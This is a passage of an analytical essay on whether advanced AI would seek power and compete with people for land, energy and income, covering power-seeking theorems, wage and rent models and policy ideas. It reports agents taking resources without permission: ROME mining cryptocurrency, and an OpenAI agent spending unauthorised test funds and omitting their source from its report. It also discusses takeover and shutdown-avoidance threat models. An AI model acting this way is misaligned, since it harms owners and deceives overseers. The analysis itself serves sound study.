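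In Gans's model, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips might choose to stay weak. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, so the paperclip AI would need a specialist in gaining power to become stronger. Because the specialist's own goal would be power, it would soon become stronger than the paperclip AI and take its resources along with everyone else's, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this and leaves the specialist off, for the same reason that people might hesitate to switch on a superintelligence.

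Gans's result depends heavily on the assumption about specialists. He acknowledges that the result could fail if the AI were better than people at designing a specialist that shared its goal, or if the AI could improve itself while keeping its original goal. The result also does not rule out people building a power-seeking AI directly.

Gans adds that an AI without power would have to get its resources by voluntary trade, so its existence could not make people worse off. This does not follow, because voluntary purchases can raise prices for other buyers, as data centers' electricity purchases have done for households in some regions.

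### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Gans starts from an AI with a known goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead looked for behavior that would serve most goals. They studied simplified worlds in which an agent moves between a limited number of states and each state gives it a reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

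Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to permanent shutdown, and the right path leads to two places, either of which the agent can stay in forever. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three endpoints, and in four of them the highest reward is on the right. So if the agent cares only about where it ends up, going right is best for two-thirds of these possible goals. With 99 places on the right, it would be best for 99% of them.

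Turner and colleagues measure power by the best result an agent can expect from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If each endpoint's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the average is 1/2 for an agent that has been shut down and 2/3 for one that can still choose between two endpoints.

In their proof, if a goal makes the left path better, swapping its reward for shutdown with its reward for one of the places on the right produces a goal that makes the right path better. Because there is a second place on the right, more goals favor going right than left. The same reasoning applies in many larger worlds, as long as one path offers a copy of everything on the other path plus something extra. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many such worlds, most goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown and keep options open.

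The theorems apply only to optimal policies in a finite world where the agent always knows what state it is in. Even AI systems that outperform people are rarely optimal in complicated settings. Counting possible goals also does not show which ones developers will choose. Turner and colleagues accept this, but warn that it may be hard to write a goal that does not reward seeking power in harmful ways.

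The largest gap in the argument that an AI system would seek physical resources is the step from keeping options open to acquiring things. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares had earlier modeled resources more directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, where an agent moves resources between regions and uses them to produce more. Their results depend on particular rules for how resources grow and how regions change, so it is unclear how far they apply to the real world.

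### Whether random goals favor acquisition

Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, with random desires. Each complete way the world could go gets a random score, and Sia chooses the action with the highest score on average. Suppose she can keep calculating digits of pi or stop to build a power plant. Every set of desires that favors the plant has a mirror image that favors calculating by the same margin, so the chance that Sia prefers the plant is exactly 50%.

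With three or more actions, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one whose results are predictable. An action with many possible results gets an average of many random scores, which is seldom very high. In one of Gallow's examples, the chances of Sia choosing each of three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also found that Sia tends to preserve present desires and to choose actions that allow more choices later, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources.

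Gallow and Turner's team reach different results partly because they allow for different kinds of goals. Sia can care about how she reaches a result as well as the result itself. She might dislike building things or interrupting her calculations. The agent at the fork cares only about where it ends up, so nothing about the path can deter it. An AI that wanted only paperclips would be more like the agent at the fork, so Gallow's result gives little reassurance if training tends to produce such AIs.

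Another reply to Gallow is that an AI planning many steps ahead would want control early, because it could use that control later for almost any purpose. Gallow answered that he was not at all confident about what an AI with random desires would favor in that case. His conclusion is therefore weakest for AIs that make long plans, the kind people worry about most.

Gallow's other objection does not assume that an AI's desires are random. Being a billionaire would help him reach many of his goals, but he is not trying to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Defenders of the thesis answer that these drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can call the drawbacks small without assuming something about the AI's desires. He is right in principle, but delay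 and failure are drawbacks for almost any goal, and both probably shrink as an agent becomes more capable.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad also distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent will pursue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops the distinction further. Agents have several goals and do not always sacrifice the rest for one of them, so a prediction of catastrophe must assume an AI that would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to countries, which may seek power without destroying all their rivals, partly because they may care a little about people elsewhere.

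In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If any increase in the chance of success counts, nearly every resource promotes nearly every goal, but an increase of one in a trillion gives an agent very little reason to act.

These are good objections to the claim that building a superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, but they are much weaker against the claim that an AI would compete with people for resources. Competition requires only that people end up with less or pay more. An AI that cared somewhat about people might outbid them for land without ever deliberately harming them.

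### More power, or a different kind

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of Bostrom's thesis against these critics. He defines an agent's power as the range of results it can bring about and how likely it can make each one. If one option expands this range in every direction, almost any agent with a goal will prefer it. He suggests that extra money, energy or computing power can have this effect, although he admits this is an idealization.

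Most real choices involve giving something up, which may make it impossible to say which option offers more power. Suppose an AI faces three possible outcomes. It can rule out one of them, which leaves a 50% chance of each of the other two, or it can raise the chance of one to 60%, which leaves a 20% chance of each of the others. The table shows the AI's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

| The AI's goal | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
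|---|---|---|
| It likes two of the outcomes | 100% | 80% |
| It likes only one of the outcomes | 50% | 60% |

An AI that would be satisfied with every outcome but one prefers to rule that one out, while an AI that would be satisfied with only one outcome prefers to make that one more likely. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. The same difficulty may arise in predicting whether an AI would buy chips or land for solar panels, since it can't spend the same money on both.

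Near-absolute power is an exception because it would let an AI achieve nearly any goal. The chance of gaining it would tempt most agents, unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to try. In a world like today's, where seizing power is risky and nobody can get all of it, Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little. The argument is therefore strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals, as Bostrom's own qualifications suggest.

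Tarsney also notes that one agent's power does not always reduce another's. If friends are ordering a pizza together and each would give way to any other who asked for different toppings, each has complete power over the toppings. But electricity is a rival resource, so an AI that gained power by acquiring it would leave less for people unless someone generated more.

### What AI agents have taken so far

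In a few documented cases, AI agents have taken small amounts of computing capacity and money without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an experimental agent from a laboratory associated with the Chinese company Alibaba, used some of the processors provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do and its tasks did not require. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the suspicious traffic occurred when the agent was running code, and they found in the logs that the agent had started the activity.

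ROME's behavior is the closest of these cases to an AI acquiring more than its task needs. It also competed with its owner in a small way, because the mining took computing power away from training and raised costs. But it is weak evidence of a lasting goal. The researchers attribute it to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, and call it one of several "instrumental side effects". Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* also describes it as a by-product of training. The word "instrumental" is puzzling, because mining cryptocurrency did not help with the tasks. The case for a lasting goal would be much stronger if ROME had kept the coins and used them to rent computers during later tasks.

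A case from June 2026 fits Omohundro's argument better. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, an OpenAI agent in training paid the fees for its task with test cryptocurrency from an account it had no permission to use. Like the chess robot that wants money for books, it sought funds to help with its task. It apparently used only what the task required, and the coins have no value outside testing, so this looks like a by-product of the task rather than a sign of a wish for wealth.

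An OpenAI agent took funds that belonged to someone else without needing a lasting goal to do so. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the agent briefly considered whether using the account was ethical, then decided that the funds were effectively abandoned. In its final report, the agent left out where the money came from.

An AI sometimes takes resources because a person told it to. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes an attack tool that runs on other people's AI models without their permission, so the owners pay for the computing. The tool may work for a long time without human approval, but it serves its operators' purposes. It is evidence that people use AI to take resources from one another, but we can learn little from it about what an AI would seek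 for itself.

Other cases may well have gone unnoticed. Alibaba's researchers learned of ROME's behavior from a firewall alert, not from their measurements of its training. OpenAI discovered on September 25 what its agent had done three months earlier.

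## Could abundance or trade leave people enough?

An AI that wanted matter and energy could still leave people enough if it found better supplies elsewhere, or if it gained more by trading with people than by taking what they have. But however abundant resources are, people still need the AI to leave them their share, and trade helps them only if they earn or own enough to live on.

### Space and the deep underground

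Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted that AIs will look beyond the biosphere because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. The rest is "wasted at the moment", according to the captions of his 2017 talk from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. He expected AIs to set their own goals and spread across the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* reports a 2016 talk in which he predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050.

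Space has practical advantages for machines. In a prediction collected by Elon University, the writer Charles Platt pointed out that machines need no air and that the asteroid belt has plenty of minerals and no rules about noise or pollution. Bardi adds that a solar panel in orbit receives 1,360 watts per square meter all the time, while the best sites on land average about 200. One panel in orbit produces nearly as much power as seven at those sites, so moving makes sense once it costs less than building the seven.

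Bardi expects AIs to keep some desert solar farms and leave people the cloudier regions, where solar panels work poorly. Even under this friendly division, AIs would mine whatever minerals remained, and people might have to live by farming and by recycling the ruins of today's cities, in smaller numbers and with less technology.

An AI could also build underground instead of in space, since machines don't need daylight and most of the Earth's metal lies far below any mine. But the deepest hole ever drilled reaches only about 12 kilometers, and energy would be limited too. Heat flows out of the Earth's interior at about 47 terawatts, a little over twice people's total rate of energy use, while sunlight reaches the planet at about 174,000 terawatts. An AI could extract heat faster than it naturally flows out, but its machines would also have to get rid of their own heat, and rock conducts heat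 slowly. A large underground AI would probably need water or air from the surface for cooling, so it would not be entirely out of people's way.

### A gap in the collectors

Yudkowsky used the same fact about sunlight to argue the opposite in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). An AI that wanted all the Sun's energy could surround it with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere. Collectors between the Sun and the Earth would turn the light into waste heat before it reached us, and crops need light to grow. People would need the AI to leave a gap in the collectors, even if it had never touched the Earth.

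The gap would be tiny. Earth's share of the Sun's light is the area of its disk divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

share = πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d²

Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometers and is 150 million kilometers from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave Earth that light to asking Bernard Arnault, a French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't send you $77 without a reason. An AI that was indifferent to people would have no reason to leave them even this small share of sunlight.

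Yudkowsky also points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes far more sunlight than people get out of it as calories, but an AI that wanted to keep everyone alive could still do so with one planet. The size of the solar system would make no difference if the AI didn't want to keep people alive.

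### Whether slight concern would be enough

This argument is about an AI that doesn't care about people at all. One commenter on the post thought it was obviously correct, but wanted Yudkowsky to respond to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who has argued that superintelligences might care about people a little. If sparing the Earth takes only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of an AI's resources, a little concern could be enough for the AI to spare it.

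Other commenters noted that Arnault does give money away, about $100 million by one estimate, which is 0.06% of his fortune and 1.3 million times the $77. But donors choose their causes, and Arnault has given to the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, not to random strangers. Yudkowsky adds that if Arnault spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out of money before he had paid for three billion things, and there are many more things than that to spend it on. A commenter replied that people are not a random cause, because they already exist and the AI cannot avoid deciding what happens to them. This is a fair reply, but an AI that has to consider people might still decide against them.

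Schmidhuber proposed building AIs whose goal is to find simple explanations for what they observe. He thought they would value people as a source of science and art, so they might leave people enough. In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such an AI could get what it wanted much faster from machines. A machine can turn one short number into a very complicated pattern and then reveal the number, which explains the whole pattern. The AI could build millions of these machines and would not need artists.

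Sparing the Earth may also cost much more than the sunlight, because the AI would have to leave the planet's matter alone too.

| Resource | Earth's share |
|---|---|
| The Sun's light | 0.000000045% |
| Mass of the eight planets | About 0.2% |
| Mass of the four rocky planets | About 50% |

Jupiter and Saturn are mostly hydrogen and helium, so an AI that needed silicon and metal might care most about the rocky planets. One commenter imagined an AI that would pay $1 for your survival but not the cost of leaving the Earth intact. Another argued that using the Earth's resources immediately would let an AI send out spacecraft sooner and reach more stars before the expansion of the universe put them out of range. An AI with slight concern for people might also value some part of human thought and prefer chips that imitate that part to actual people.

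Some commenters thought self-interest could protect people even from an AI with no concern for them. One suggested that the AI might suspect it was in a simulation built to test how it treats its creators. If it would lose everything by failing, even a one-in-a-billion chance of being tested would justify giving up the sunlight. But the AI could just as easily imagine a tester who wanted it to keep the sunlight.

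Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, argued in the comments that an AI would gain almost nothing from the atoms in human bodies, while people would resist and other AIs would stop trusting an AI that killed for gain. He compared this to the United States, which could easily occupy Costa Rica but would gain too little to make it worthwhile. Others replied that a superintelligence with advanced enough technology could kill everyone while losing almost nothing. Barnett's argument seems fairly strong for an AI that shares the world with armed governments and rival AIs. But it understates what the AI would gain, because people's land and sunlight are worth far more than the atoms in their bodies.

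Both sides can agree that abundance alone does not protect people. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care about people at all, whether it would care about them as they are, and how much it would give up by sparing the Earth. Nobody can measure a future AI's concern for people, and how much it would give up depends on technology that does not exist yet.

### Hot dogs and buns

Trade could give an AI a selfish reason to leave people their resources. People who expect this usually cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky explains it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

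| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. So Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each ends up with 30 of both, and compared with making everything itself, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five. They traded at two buns per hot dog, but any rate between 1.5 and 2.25 would have left both better off.

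Trade leaves both countries better off only compared with leaving each other alone. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a reply to Yudkowsky, points out that David Ricardo's original theory assumes each side can refuse to trade. If Freedonia could conquer Sylvania, it could force the Sylvanians to make hot dogs without pay. It might also want their land more than their labor. Trade saves Freedonia one hour. If taking Sylvania's fields would save it two, and it could take them easily, a selfish Freedonia would do so.

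### A wage that nobody can live on

Even if nobody uses force, people may not earn enough from trade to live on. Suppose a machine costs $2 an hour, including its purchase price, and in that hour can do as much cleaning as 4 people or as much design work as 100. Companies can order as many machines as they like, so competition keeps the price at $2 an hour. Customers can then get an hour's worth of one person's cleaning for 50 cents, or of one person's design work for 2 cents, so no worker can charge more than that.

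People's comparative advantage is in cleaning, where they earn 25 times as much as in design. They gain by specializing in it, as the theory predicts, but they earn $4 for an eight-hour day. If food and housing cost $40 a day, they will starve unless they have another source of income.

Optimists about wages accept this possibility. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people will own the AIs and spend much of the gains on things other people can produce. When a reader objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat, he agreed, and called his case plausible and supported by history but not a mathematical deduction. *On comparative advantage and AGI* likewise points out that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

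Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, gives the best-known argument that wages could stay high. The argument depends on machines being scarce. Suppose some amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing power for medicine would give up $1,000 an hour, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patients.

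The same thing can happen to the cleaners. If chips are so scarce that a machine-hour sells for $200 instead of $2, it costs $50 to have a machine do the cleaning a person does in an hour, and a human cleaner could earn up to $400 a day, even though the machines clean as well as before. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reached a similar result in a 2025 model, where people's wages come to depend on the cost of the computing power needed to do their work, and labor's share of total income shrinks toward zero.

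Readers told Smith that he underestimated how cheap computing would become. He answered that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more of what AI does best, so the value of AI's time keeps rising. But extra copies of an AI earn less and less at the same job. A billionth stock-trading program would make hardly any profit, so its owner would move it to other work, and eventually to cleaning. The price of a machine-hour can stay far above its production cost only while something prevents companies from making more machines. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, the software engineer Steve Newman objects more broadly that Smith's model relies on simplifications that no longer hold when AI is strong enough.

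Smith thinks machines will stay scarce because the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. The memory shortage supports his view for now, and may last until 2030. But factories have been getting more expensive for decades, and the world's computing power has still grown enormously.

Smith makes an exception for resources that people and AI both need. A shortage of chips limits only AI, but energy and land could go to either, and AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food. He notes that farms take most of the water from the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short, and that export crops are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. In his 2026 repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he gave this exception much more prominence, saying that the real economic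 danger is AI taking so much land and energy that people have too little, rather than the loss of jobs.

### How scarce land could push wages down

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz described this danger in 2017. If machines can do people's work and investors can keep building more machines, then any resource that both people and machines need, but that nobody can produce more of, becomes expensive. The owners of that resource gain, and people who live by their labor may lose.

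Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula to show how this could happen:

output = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

L is labor (human or AI), K is equipment and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage is a × output ÷ L, and the rent on an acre is c × output ÷ W.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and AI multiplies labor and equipment by 1,000 while the amount of land stays the same. Output rises about 500-fold, but there are 1,000 times as many workers, so the wage falls by half. If better technology also doubles A, the wage returns to where it started. This is why Barnett thinks wages could hold steady or even rise for many years after AI can do every job.

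Rent is a much bigger problem. With the better technology, the economy produces 1,000 times as much on the same land, so the rent of an acre rises 1,000-fold. Feeding a person takes about half an acre of cropland, which now rents for about $80 a year in the United States, or 22 cents a day. After a 1,000-fold increase, it would rent for about $220 a day. Someone who still earned $200 a day could not afford the land needed to grow their food. Further improvements in technology would raise wages and rents by the same percentage, so they would help only if they also increased the amount of food grown per acre.

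These exponents are only an illustration, and the formula treats all land as alike. Bardi notes that solar panels do best in deserts, so the rent of rainy farmland might rise much less. But Barnett does not think technology can offset scarcity forever. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

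In the past, hunger put a floor under wages. When workers starved, labor became scarcer and employers had to pay the survivors more. AI would remove this floor, because machines could replace the workers who died. Barnett guesses there is about a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance within 100 years. He stresses that this forecast is about wages, and that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

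### How much people resemble horses

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull things, but their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. City land for stables and the time people spent looking after horses had become more valuable for other uses. Smith says food scarcity did not cause the decline, since calories had become cheaper.

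People differ from horses mainly in what they can own and decide. A horse did not own its stable or keep its earnings, and somebody else chose whether to feed it. In the land example, a person who owned half an acre could grow food on it or rent it out for $220 a day. People can also vote for a pension, pass a law that protects farmland, or choose a human waiter because they like talking to one. The horse comparison is not very convincing for someone with property in a well-run democracy, but it fits much better for someone who has only their labor to sell and whose government would not support them.

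Property and law protect people only as long as those with more power respect them. Yudkowsky mentions Native Americans, who make a better comparison than horses because they held land, governed themselves and traded with Europeans for centuries. They lost much of their land through war and broken treaties, but they also lost a great deal by legal means. After the Dawes Act of 1887 divided tribal land into individual plots, the government sold what it called the surplus to settlers, and many Native owners sold their plots or lost them because they could not pay the taxes. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about 90 million of their 138 million acres, under laws in which they had almost no say.

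### Guaranteeing people a share

Governments could reserve land and energy for people, which Smith now favors. Cropland covers about 12% of the world's land outside Antarctica, so keeping all of it for food would still leave AI plenty of room. Companies could not bid for this land to build data centers, so they could not drive up its rent. The main objection is that competition between countries would tempt each government to weaken its limits.

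Taxes would give people some of the proceeds from AI while letting it grow. Smith suggests taxing AI's owners, but companies can move profits and data centers to countries with lower taxes. Land cannot move, and taxing it does not reduce the supply, so Korinek and Stiglitz saw taxes on such resources as a way to compensate workers without holding back production. In the land example, land earns 10% of all income however large the economy becomes. If every acre cost the same, the world's cropland would earn 12% of that land income, so a tax of 1.2% of total income would pay the rent on the land that feeds everyone. The tax would be small, but people who lived on the money it raised would depend on a government that might no longer need them.

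Shares in AI companies would give people an income that grew with the machine economy. But people can sell shares, and poor families may need the money immediately. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly 150 million citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold theirs for very little to buyers who became rich. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post expected people to similarly lose everything to AIs that were much better at making deals, and suggested a basic income so that the losses would not be permanent. Alaska avoids this problem by putting oil money into a public fund that residents cannot sell and paying each resident a yearly dividend. However, since 2016 the state's politicians have often paid out less than the original formula provides. A national fund would also not help people in the many countries without large AI companies.

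In 2024, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed giving AIs some legal rights, including the rights to own property and make contracts. They reasoned that an AI whose owner can shut it down or retrain it at any time has little to lose by turning on people. Suppose such an AI values its expected future at 10, and an attempt to seize power has a 20% chance of winning it 400 and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The attempt is worth 80 on average, so the AI makes it. If the AI could keep its earnings and enforce its contracts, its future might be worth 100, and it would do better to keep trading. In the comments, Barnett made a similar point using the example of a completely selfish man who obeys the law so that people will keep doing business with him.

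The main objection is that an AI with property would compete with people to buy land and energy, and would keep profits that would otherwise go to human shareholders. Giving an AI legal rights also protects people less as the AI becomes stronger. If its chance of seizing power rose from 20% to 50%, the attempt would be worth 200 to it, twice as much as a lifetime of honest trade.
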